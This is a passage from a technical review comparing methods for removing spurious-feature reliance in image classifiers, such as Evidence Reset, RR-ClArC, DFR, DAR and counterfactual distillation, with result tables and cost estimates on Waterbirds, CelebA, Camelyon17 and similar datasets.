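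Wang and Lu removed two of these advantages separately and averaged the results over both datasets and both networks. Without the true labels in training, aligned accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy from 85.6% to 84.9%. Without the option to skip an image, the two accuracies fell to 95.3% and 85.1%. Neither advantage alone explains much of the lead over the image edit. A closer comparison would also give the image edit a small trained module and the option to skip an image.

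Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Wang and Lu report a residual, which is the distance between the repaired output and the classifier's output on the reference image, divided by the same distance for the unedited output. Giving the classifier the reference image would produce a residual of 0, but image-level removal scores 0.36 on Waterbirds and 0.41 on UrbanCars, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for Evidence Reset. The images used for image-level removal therefore seem to differ from the reference images, even though Wang and Lu say both were edited the same way.

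The accuracies also suggest that the image edit did not simply move every bird to the opposite kind of background. Doing so would turn aligned images into conflicting ones and vice versa, so a different group would become the worst, but worst-group accuracy would stay about the same. The image edit raised it by 10 points.

The tests with inaccurate masks raise further doubts. In these tests, Evidence Reset has a worst-group accuracy of 85.4% on Waterbirds with exact masks, although the main comparison gives 93.8%. Cutting holes that total 40% of the mask's area lowers accuracy to 70.7%, while enlarging the mask by 40% lowers it only to 80.9%. Wang and Lu recommend slightly oversized masks, which makes sense because a hole leaves part of the background in place. But the background fills most of a typical Waterbirds picture, so a mask 40% larger would often cover the bird too and leave almost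 nothing to identify it by. The main result has the same direction in all four combinations of dataset and network, but its exact size is less certain.

### Masking regions or turning them down

Achara and colleagues don't assume that anyone has a mask. They estimate where the spurious feature acts, using attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a model's prediction:

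1. Train two helper models on roughly balanced data, one to predict the label and one to predict the spurious feature.
2. For each image, make an attribution map for the faulty model and for each helper, and rank the cells of a grid by their contribution.
3. Build a shortcut map from the cells where the faulty model's ranking matches the spurious-feature model's more closely than the balanced model's ranking can explain.
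4. Build a task map the same way, from the match between the faulty model and the balanced model that the spurious-feature model can't explain.
5. Find eight recurring patterns in these maps, and use the patterns that fit an image in place of its own noisier map.

For the image edit, they mask the grid cells that score highest on the shortcut map, avoiding cells that score high on the task map. For the internal edit, they multiply the representation *h* at each location *i* by a factor:

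*h*ᵢ′ = (1 − *S*ᵢ)(1 + *T*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ

*S* comes from the shortcut map and *T* from the task map, once their overlap is removed, and both range from 0 to 1. The edit suppresses the spurious feature by setting values to zero where *S* = 1, and amplifies the core feature by doubling values where *S* = 0 and *T* = 1.

Masking has no counterpart to the amplification, so it is fairer to compare masking with suppression alone. The table uses the recurring patterns and gives the largest gap between groups, in percentage points, followed by accuracy. The results are averages over four independently trained models, and the test sets contain equal numbers from each group.

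| Dataset | Network | No edit | Image masked | Suppression only | Suppression and amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 24.2 / 89.1% | 25.9 / 90.4% | 19.0 / 91.6% | 18.8 / 92.8% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 41.6 / 81.4% | 42.5 / 82.5% | 36.4 / 84.2% | 31.9 / 85.1% |
| CheXpert | ResNet-50 | 41.4 / 76.5% | 35.5 / 77.0% | 42.4 / 77.0% | 41.3 / 76.8% |
| CheXpert | ViT-B/16 | 36.9 / 79.8% | 29.6 / 80.9% | 23.1 / 82.8% | 24.1 / 83.0% |
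| Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 39.8 / 84.7% | 49.5 / 80.6% | 40.5 / 84.5% | 36.3 / 85.7% |
| Camelyon17 | ViT-B/16 | 31.6 / 87.0% | 39.5 / 83.5% | 29.9 / 87.2% | 28.5 / 87.7% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 27.6 / 86.9% | 28.8 / 86.2% | 21.8 / 88.6% | 19.9 / 88.5% |
| CelebA | ViT-B/16 | 23.7 / 87.2% | 28.1 / 86.4% | 22.3 / 88.1% | 19.7 / 88.5% |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet-50 | 25.0 / 79.7% | 27.2 / 79.4% | 25.5 / 79.3% | 24.0 / 80.0% |
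| ISIC2019 | ViT-B/16 | 38.2 / 76.3% | 34.5 / 76.9% | 39.4 / 76.9% | 30.8 / 76.6% |

Suppression alone, without the amplification, still leaves a smaller gap than masking in eight of the ten rows. But it clearly beats the unedited model only on Waterbirds, on CheXpert with the ViT, and on CelebA with the ResNet. Elsewhere its effect is no larger than the variation between the four models.

On Camelyon17 and ISIC2019, the gains come mainly from amplifying the core feature. Amplification alone narrows the ResNet's gap on Camelyon17 by 4.3 points and the ViT's gap on ISIC2019 by 6.4 points, while suppression alone changes these gaps little or widens them slightly. The spurious feature has no consistent location in either dataset, so a spatial map can suppress little of it. Amplification can improve accuracy on these datasets without removing any of the spurious feature's influence.

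The image edit worked best on CheXpert with the ResNet. When Achara and colleagues used each image's own map instead of the recurring patterns, masking narrowed the gap by 11.8 points and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. With the same maps, suppression left the gap unchanged and the combined edit narrowed it by 5.2 points. The 5.9-point reduction from masking in the table is less convincing, because masking random cells outside the shortcut regions narrowed the gap by 5.7 points.

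The location of an edit matters in most other cases. On Waterbirds with the ResNet, random masks lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and masks on the task regions lowered it by 26.5 points. Masks on the shortcut regions raised it slightly. Shuffling the locations of the internal suppression usually removed its benefit or made results worse.

The two edits also differ in strength. The masks cover 12.5% of each image, but the bird fills only 13.4% of an average image in this version of Waterbirds, so at least 85% of the background stays visible. The internal edit can weaken every location and, in the ViT, does so at each of the twelve layers. The weak results for masking on Waterbirds therefore don't show that a complete image edit would fail. Wang and Lu's image edit, which removed the whole background, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that masks also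 give the model unfamiliar inputs.

They also tried repeating the internal edit, recalculating the maps each time. After five rounds with the ViT, the gap had narrowed by 17.7 points on Waterbirds and 20.3 on CheXpert, compared with 9.7 and 12.8 after one round. With the ResNet, repetition helped on CelebA, made almost no difference on Waterbirds, and reduced or reversed the gains on the other three datasets. On CheXpert, five rounds left the gap 6.2 points wider than with no edit.

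### Which layer to edit

Both papers find that the choice of layer affects the result, but they favour different layers. Wang and Lu applied their trained reset at a series of fixed depths. This comparison is their best evidence for editing inside the network, because only the location of the edit changes and the amount of training stays the same. The table compares worst-group accuracy at each depth with that of the image edit.

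| Where the edit acts | Waterbirds: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 84.6% | 86.8% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Depth 0.10 | 87.6% | 88.5% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Depth 0.25 | 89.8% | 91.1% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Depth 0.50 | 90.3% | 91.8% | 72.1% | 74.9% |
| Depth 0.67 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| Depth 0.83 | 85.7% | 87.8% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Depth 0.92 | 81.9% | 83.6% | 61.7% | 64.8% |
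| Chosen for each image | 93.1% | 94.5% | 76.0% | 78.6% |

At a depth of 0.10, the reset acts close to the pixels, so most of its lead over the image edit there probably comes from the training. Moving the reset to a depth of 0.50 adds another 2.7 to 4.8 points, but at a depth of 0.92, the trained reset does worse than the image edit. Wang and Lu suggest that the reset has too little context at the earliest layers to fill in the missing region, and that by the late layers the background has already spread beyond that region.

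Choosing a layer for each image raises worst-group accuracy, averaged over all four settings, from 82.7% with the best fixed layer to 85.6%. Most of this gain depends on the locality and withdrawability scores. When Wang and Lu trained the selector without them, the average was 82.9%. In UrbanCars, the background and the object beside the car are also best edited at different depths. Editing the background first and then the object gave 80.1% in the worst group, compared with 78.3% for editing both at one layer. Editing only the background gave 68.1%, partly because the model then relied slightly more on the object.

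Achara and colleagues got their best overall results with the ResNet by rescaling the outputs of its last two stages, at depths of about 0.8 and 1.0 on Wang and Lu's scale. Both depths are usually past lock-in. Rescaling all four stages widened the gap by an average of 11.9 points. With the ViT, the average reduction in the gap rose as more layers were edited, from 1.5 points for the last layer alone to 7.4 for all twelve.

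The type of edit may explain the difference. Wang and Lu fill a region with values close to those the network would compute from a real image. Achara and colleagues shrink the existing values, possibly to zero, and in a ResNet's early layers this may disturb all the later layers. Late edits can still help too, since in Wang and Lu's tests the reset at a depth of 0.83 raised the ResNet's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.6% to 85.7%.

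In the ViT, the part of the layer matters as much as the depth. An attention head computes

output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q* and *K*, the queries and keys, determine how much each patch draws on every other patch, *V* holds the information each patch passes on, and *d* is the length of a key. Rescaling *V* weakens what the background patches contribute without directly changing where attention goes, and this narrowed the gap by 7.4 points on average. Rescaling *Q* and *K* instead widened it by 6.6 points.

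Achara and colleagues chose these settings using the same results they report, which gave the internal edit a further advantage over masking. The averages in their layer comparison match those of their main results on the test images. A team with a new model would have to choose the layer using validation data, which may contain very few conflicting images.

### Encoding a feature without relying on it

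Developers often check a repair with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the spurious feature from the representation. A probe can succeed even when the model encodes the feature but doesn't use it. In the two-value representation from earlier, the first value encodes the bird and the second encodes the background. If the final layer has weights (1, 0), the background has no effect on the label, but a probe can still predict the background perfectly from the second value.

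The reverse problem arises when an edit removes the wrong direction. Projecting out a direction *v* just before a linear final layer amounts to subtracting (*w*ᵀ*v*)*v* from that layer's weights *w*. If *w*ᵀ*v* = 0, the edit doesn't change the score, however well *v* separates land from water. The classifier may be using a different direction that also encodes the background. Vitry and colleagues (2026) report that in frozen vision models, the spurious directions that affect decisions need not match the annotated ones. A team that fits *v* to background labels could therefore remove the intended direction and still leave the model relying on a spurious feature.

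Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, give evidence that models encode spurious features they have not learned to use. They used automatic concept discovery to find visual patterns that a shortcut-trained model relied on, then looked for the same patterns in a model trained without the bias. In the unbiased model, the patterns were still separable and occupied coherent regions of the image. In the biased model, they remained traceable through most layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools information from across the image.

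A probe for such a pattern might therefore succeed on both models, even though only one has the fault. Gröbner and colleagues also weakened the patterns directly and found that this changed how much the model relied on them. Intervening on a pattern tests its influence on the output, which a probe does not measure.

Skewed data makes probes even harder to interpret, because a probe can then predict the background from the bird's shape alone. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that test a layer for one concept at a time, because they also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the label or with each other. Testing the probe on balanced data avoids this error, but it still doesn't show whether the classifier uses the background.

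A low score on a linear probe doesn't show that an edit removed the spurious feature, since a nonlinear classifier may still recover it. The important test for a fixed classifier is whether its output still depends on that feature.

The internal scores that Achara and colleagues use have a similar limitation. Their shortcut alignment score measures how closely the faulty model's attribution map matches the spurious-feature model's, after accounting for the balanced model. During the repeated edits of the ResNet on CheXpert, this score fell from 0.119 to 0.069, as it would if the repair were working, but the gap between groups grew.

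A more direct test is to change only the spurious feature and see how the model's predictions change. *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 study of training methods, uses this kind of test, controlling the foreground and the shortcut separately and comparing how much a model relies on each. The study finds that reliance on a shortcut is easiest to reduce when the shortcut can be isolated from the foreground. That result concerns retrained models, but it fits the pattern in Achara and colleagues' tests, where suppression worked on the Waterbirds backgrounds and had little effect on the hospital differences in Camelyon17.

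Wang and Lu ran a test of this kind on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. The same objects appear on backgrounds taken either from their own class or from random classes. The unedited ResNet-50 was 14.1 points less accurate with random backgrounds, and Evidence Reset reduced the difference to 7.7 points. For ViT-B/16, the difference fell from 13.1 to 7.0 points. By this measure, more than half of the background's influence on accuracy remained after Evidence Reset.

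## How much retraining each approach needs, and what it buys

A team that can train its model further may refit the last layer, the later layers or the whole network, using its original images or edited ones. Retraining requires labels and computing time only once, and most retrained models process new images as fast as before.

A projection such as P-ClArC needs no retraining and is the repair that takes the least work. It needs some images labelled for the spurious feature to compute a concept activation vector, and Delzer and Bender computed one in seconds, even without a graphics card. Masking needs no training either, but it needs a mask for every new image.

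### Refitting the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced, is the best-known form of last-layer retraining. Its premise is that a network trained on skewed data learns to represent the bird as well as the background. The fault then lies in the final layer, which gives the background too much weight. The repair has three steps:

1. Collect a set with the same number of images from every group.
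2. Run them through the network up to the last representation, which stays fixed.
3. Train the final layer on these representations.

In the earlier two-value example, the final layer has weights (1, 2) for bird and background. In a balanced set, water and land are equally common behind each kind of bird. The background value no longer helps predict the label, so training reduces its weight towards 0, and the gull's score rises from −1 towards +1.

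DFR needs group labels only for the balanced set, converges within a few passes through that set, and adds no computation at prediction time. But the smallest group limits the size of the set. If a team has only eight images of waterbirds on land, it can use only eight images from each of the four groups.

The balanced images should also be new to the network. Delzer and Bender had no spare images, so they reused training images. In most of their tests, the faulty model already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. DFR did much better on a dataset that supplied 93 images per group, where the faulty model classified 81.6% of the balanced set correctly before retraining. There, DFR raised average group accuracy on test images from 72.5% to 82.7%.

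### Replacing the average before the last layer

According to Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, DFR also suffers from a step just before the final layer. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces many grids of numbers, called channels. Global average pooling then reduces each channel *j* to its mean over all *N* locations:

*h*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *A*ⱼᵢ

Suppose one channel responds to webbed feet in the middle of the picture and to waves at the edge. Averaging the channel over the picture mixes the two signals, so the final layer can only keep or discard them together.

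Chew and Wang measured how much networks rely on a spurious feature in Dominoes, a dataset that joins a photograph to a handwritten digit. The label describes the photograph, and the digit is the spurious feature. They replaced one half of an image at a time and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph's share of the total effect was 69.9% after standard training, 81.6% after DFR, and 95.6% in a network trained with digits uncorrelated with the label. Whole channels often responded about equally to both halves, but single locations within a channel mostly responded to one or the other.

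Their method, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted sum:

*h*ⱼ = Σᵢ *a*ⱼᵢ*A*ⱼᵢ

A small attention module computes the weights *a* from the channels, so the weights differ from image to image. Training on a balanced set updates only this module and the final layer. On Dominoes, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%.

The table gives accuracy on conflicting images for a ResNet-18 without pretraining. DFR and DAR used 1,000 balanced images, which were also in the training data for the other two methods. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high loss. It needs a group label for every training image.

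| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | DAR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| Spuco-Animals (four classes, varied backgrounds) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| Spawrious (generated pictures of dogs) | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| CelebA hair colour | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% |

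DAR beat DFR by 1 to 4 points throughout. The number of retrained weights doesn't explain the lead. On Spuco-Animals, a version of DFR that also retrained the last convolutional layer did only modestly better than plain DFR, even though it had more trainable weights than DAR.

The lead on Waterbirds is just 1.3 points. One possible reason, based on Wang and Lu's lock-in result, is that by the late layers information about the background has usually spread to the bird's locations, where spatial weights can't separate it. In Chew and Wang's test on coloured digits, where colour was the spurious feature, DAR did no better than DFR because the colour and the digit overlap completely. DAR would probably also add little when the spurious feature is a hospital's stain.

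### Penalising sensitivity in the later layers

P-ClArC removes a direction from the representation and leaves the weights alone. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, keep the direction and train the later layers to ignore it. Their method, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + *λ*(∇ₕ[*m* · *f*₂(*h*)] · *v*)²

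Here *f*₂ denotes the later layers, *v* is the concept activation vector, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₕ measures how fast the class scores change with each value in *h*, so the bracket measures how fast they change when *h* moves along *v*. The layers that compute *h* stay fixed, because *v* might otherwise stop pointing along the spurious feature.

The vector *m* combines the class scores. Dreyer and colleagues set each entry to +1 or −1 at random for every image, because a feature's effects on different scores could cancel out in a plain sum. Setting all entries but one to zero limits the repair to one class. A model can then stop treating a timestamp as evidence for a tench (a fish) and still use similar patterns to recognise a digital clock.

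With a final bird weight of 1, a background weight of 2 and *v* = (0, 1), the score changes by 2 for each unit along *v*, so the penalty is 4*λ*. The penalty falls to 0 when the background weight reaches 0. With the tilted vector (0.6, 0.8) and the bird weight still at 1, it falls to 0 only when the background weight reaches −0.75. RR-ClArC therefore depends on an accurate vector as much as P-ClArC does.

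For this reason, Dreyer and colleagues compute *v* from the covariance between the representation and the feature's label, using images from one class. For a feature with two values, *v* runs along the line between the two average representations, like the *d* in LEACE. They checked *v* by adding known features to images and measuring how the representation moved. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, *v* had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average movement, compared with below 0.6 for vectors from fitted classifiers and regressions.

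A-ClArC, an earlier related method, uses P-ClArC's formula but sets the reference point to the average of images that contain the spurious feature. Every image then seems to contain the feature, so it carries no information, and further training makes the later layers stop relying on it.

The table compares these methods on a ResNet-18. Each cell gives accuracy on test images without the spurious feature, then on images with it. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a pixel-level counterpart of RR-ClArC, penalises sensitivity to pixels inside a mask.

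| Repair | Hand X-rays, raised brightness | Skin lesions, hidden bit pattern | ImageNet, timestamp | CelebA, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1%, 46.3% | 81.8%, 56.8% | 66.7%, 52.9% | 96.8%, 58.3% |
| RRR | 74.5%, 47.9% | 78.7%, 61.1% | 66.4%, 59.1% | 95.5%, 74.7% |
| P-ClArC | 75.0%, 70.7% | 60.8%, 59.9% | 67.0%, 61.7% | 96.5%, 64.4% |
| A-ClArC | 74.8%, 57.4% | 77.1%, 65.0% | 65.0%, 63.3% | 96.1%, 62.9% |
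| RR-ClArC | 71.1%, 74.2% | 78.5%, 71.2% | 66.5%, 64.0% | 95.8%, 75.3% |

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC used the same kind of vector, but only RR-ClArC trained the network to ignore it. That training added between 2 and 11 points on images with the spurious feature. RRR helped least with the brightness and the bit pattern, because both cover the entire image and a mask can't separate them from the hand or the lesion.

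All methods here ran for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. An epoch of ordinary training on CelebA with the ResNet-18 took 27 seconds on one V100 graphics card, compared with 35 for RR-ClArC and 42 for RRR. On the skin lesions with EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, an epoch took 105 seconds for ordinary training, 108 for RR-ClArC and 1,383 for RRR.

### Adding counterfactual images to the training data

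Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) is the main image-level rival to these methods. It repairs the training data and then retrains on them. Bender and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. For each image, generate a counterfactual image that the faulty model assigns to the other class.
2. Show the pair to a teacher, who decides whether the core feature has changed.
3. If only the spurious feature has changed, add the new image to the training data with the original label. Otherwise discard it.
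4. Retrain the model on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

Given an image of a waterbird on water, the generator might replace the water with forest, because that is enough to make the faulty model predict "landbird". The teacher still labels the image a waterbird, so it joins the training data as a waterbird on land, the group with the fewest images. CFKD can also add images to a group that has no real ones, whereas DFR and Group DRO need some real images from every group.

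The team needs no group labels and doesn't have to know the spurious feature in advance, but the teacher has to judge every generated image. In a test on the synthetic squares, the model improved whether the teacher was a person, a trained network or an automatic check against masks. A teacher that answered at random reduced the model to guessing, so the extra images alone don't explain the improvement.

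CFKD uses its own metric, feedback accuracy, to choose between versions of the repaired model. This is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A high value means the model changes its answer mainly when the core feature changes.

### Results with a thousand images

Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with competing methods on five datasets. Four had 1,000 images each and a correlation of 0.96 between the label and the spurious feature, so the two agree in 98% of images if both are evenly split. The fifth, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles. The model has to distinguish resting follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells around the egg, and the spurious feature is the follicle's size.

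The table gives average group accuracy. "Smiling" is the task with the copyright tag, and the "Untargeted" column shows the effect of adding random variations from the same kind of generator.

| Dataset | None | Untargeted | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
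| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on four datasets and second to RR-ClArC on Camelyon17, but its success depends on the generator. With FastDiME instead of the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), it reached 88.1% on the squares, 60.6% on Smiling, and only 50.8% on Camelyon17, where the unrepaired model scored higher.

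Bender and colleagues gave the rival methods perfect group labels and gave CFKD none, which they regard as a disadvantage for CFKD. But CFKD's teacher in these tests was an oracle, a network trained for the same task on additional data without the spurious correlation. A team with such data could train its own model on it. The results therefore show how CFKD performs with a very reliable teacher, and a human teacher may make more mistakes.

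The advantage also shrinks when the model starts from a better representation. Bender and colleagues fitted a classifier for Camelyon17 to the output of UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images, with and without fine-tuning UNI itself.

| Model | No repair | DFR | CFKD | CFKD's lead over DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% | 6.8 points |
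| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 2.3 points |
| UNI, fixed | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% | 1.6 points |

UNI relied less on the hospital before correction, so there was less to correct. Yet neither corrected version of UNI matched the corrected ResNet-18. RR-ClArC, which performed best on this dataset, was not tested on UNI.

### The same faulty models, with worst-group results

The 2026 study by Delzer and Bender extends this comparison, but it is not an independent replication. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, and the scores for Group DRO, P-ClArC and CFKD are identical wherever the papers overlap. The DFR scores differ, and on Camelyon17 DFR reaches 63.2% in the 2026 study, compared with 71.9% in the 2025 paper.

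The study adds a second version of four datasets. In the symmetric version, both classes are 98% aligned. In the asymmetric version, one class is 98% aligned and the other is evenly split, so only one group is rare. In both versions, each rare group has 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 on each dataset and applied every repair to that model. Each cell below gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

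| Dataset | None | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
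| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
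| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Averaged over the nine datasets, average group accuracy is 64.7% without repair, 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. The P-ClArC figure reflects some retraining, because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the layers after the projection.

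This ranking does not match the number of weights retrained. CFKD had higher average group accuracy than Group DRO on eight of the nine datasets, even though CFKD trained only the final layer and Group DRO trained the whole network. In most of these tests, Group DRO had only eight real images from each rare group, and the network had already fitted them.

CFKD and DFR retrained the same layer, so their results differ mainly because of the data. On the symmetric squares, DFR scored 52.1% with its 32 images, and CFKD scored 94.5% with generated images added to the training set. A new final layer could have reached 94.5% only if the fixed representation already contained the brightness of the square, which supports DFR's premise. The CFKD result also points to the shortage of balanced images as the reason for DFR's low score, whereas Delzer and Bender suggest that the last layer may be the wrong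 place to repair such simple features.

The Camelyon17 results favour the representation edits. In the symmetric version, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC reached 68.7% and 62.6% in the worst group, compared with 45.9% for CFKD. In the asymmetric version, CFKD lowered the worst group's score. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause by inspecting the generated slides, because a non-pathologist can't tell what a correct counterfactual slide looks like. RR-ClArC also failed to raise the average in this version, and DFR did best.

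### When nobody has the group labels

Every repair in this comparison except CFKD needs group labels, which few real datasets have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy maps the regions of each image that influenced the model, then clusters similar maps. A person then decides which clusters reflect a spurious feature.

SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the cluster boundaries had to be drawn by hand on two-dimensional plots. The labels for the squares were nearly perfect. On the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy placed 30 images in one rare group, but only 20% of them belonged there. On the hair-colour data, it often sorted faces by background colour instead of gender.

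The table shows average group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1%, 52.1% | 61.3%, 64.2% | 78.6%, 76.1% | 79.6%, 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9%, 68.8% | 77.1%, 76.8% | 85.2%, 76.2% | 92.4%, 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5%, 54.0% | 56.3%, 59.6% | 65.9%, 64.6% | 68.7%, 57.0% |
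| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8%, 77.5% | 81.0%, 77.0% | 81.5%, 76.5% | 75.1%, 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7%, 76.1% | 79.2%, 73.5% | 76.6%, 78.3% | 79.8%, 68.8% |

RR-ClArC lost 11 to 12 points on Smiling and Follicles, and on Follicles it ended below the unrepaired model. But on the symmetric squares it gained 7 points with labels almost identical to the true ones. That gain reflects the difficulty of choosing settings with so few validation images, not better labels. Differences of a few points in the main table may have the same cause.

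RR-ClArC requires choosing a layer, vector, penalty and strength *λ*, for which Delzer and Bender tried values from 0.1 to 10 million. They kept the version with the best average group accuracy on the validation set. When a rare group has only two validation images, a version can classify both correctly by luck. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric hair-colour data, projecting at layer 1 gave the highest validation accuracy, but projecting at layer 6 gave the highest test accuracy. For RR-ClArC on Follicles with SpRAy labels, validation and test accuracy were unrelated.

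Methods with fewer settings are less prone to this problem because fewer versions could score best by chance. CFKD avoids it because feedback accuracy doesn't depend on the two real images. CFKD also has many settings, but Delzer and Bender mostly kept the defaults because a full search would have taken too long.

### The cost of a million test images

The table brings together the requirements of each method. The times come from different datasets and machines, so only large differences mean much.

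| Part retrained | Method | Labels | Time for the repair | Extra work per test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P-ClArC | spurious feature, for some images | seconds | one projection |
| None | FastDiME on every image | spurious feature, to train a guide classifier | none for the model under repair | 2.8 seconds |
| Last layer | DFR | groups, for a balanced set | a few epochs | none |
| Pooling and last layer | DAR | a balanced set | not reported | a small attention module |
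| Later layers | P-ClArC with fine-tuning | groups, for training and validation images | 1 to 2 minutes | one projection |
| Later layers | RR-ClArC | spurious feature, for some images | 6 minutes for ten epochs on CelebA | none |
| Last layer or whole network | CFKD | a teacher's verdict on each generated image | days, mostly for generating images | none |
| Whole network | Group DRO | groups, for every training image | up to 2 hours on small datasets | none |

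Suppose a team wants to repair a model before using it to classify a million photographs of faces. Ten epochs of RR-ClArC on CelebA, at 35.2 seconds each, take just under 6 minutes. Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values of *λ*, and testing that many at ten epochs each would take about 2 hours and 10 minutes. The repaired model then classifies the photographs at its original speed.

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and edit every photograph. In the test by Weng and colleagues, FastDiME took 46 minutes to edit 1,000 CelebA faces, so a million would take 32 days on one graphics card. Editing would take longer than the single RR-ClArC run after about 130 photographs, and longer than the full search after about 2,800. These timings come from different machines, but even a card ten times as fast would need more than three days to edit a million photographs.

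Newer generators narrow the gap. In the 2026 comparison by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, DiDAE edited 14.3 CelebA faces per second, or 19 hours for the million. Several models can share the same edited photographs, but each needs its own RR-ClArC search. At these speeds, the two methods would take the same total time for about nine models.

CFKD runs its generator only during training, so the generation time doesn't depend on how many photographs the repaired model later classifies. Delzer and Bender made four counterfactual images for each of 1,000 training and validation images. They give no running time, but at SCE's measured speed of about 0.02 images per second, 4,000 images would take two to three days, plus the time to train the diffusion model. If the teacher were a person, they would also have to judge 4,000 pairs of images.

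## When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Most repairs lower accuracy on some images, even when they help the worst group. There are three possible causes:

- The spurious feature was useful. Water behind a bird is evidence for "waterbird", so a model that ignores it does worse on waterbirds whose shape is hard to make out.
- The edit damaged a core feature. A mask may cut off part of the bird, or a projection may remove information about its shape.
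- The model fell back on something worse. Without the background, a watermark may decide the label, or the model may learn a poorer rule for recognising birds.

These causes affect accuracy in different ways. Losing a useful cue lowers accuracy on aligned images and usually raises it on conflicting ones. Damage to a core feature can lower accuracy in every group, even on images that never contained the spurious feature. If the model now relies on a watermark instead, accuracy drops where the watermark conflicts with the label.

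### The value of the lost cue

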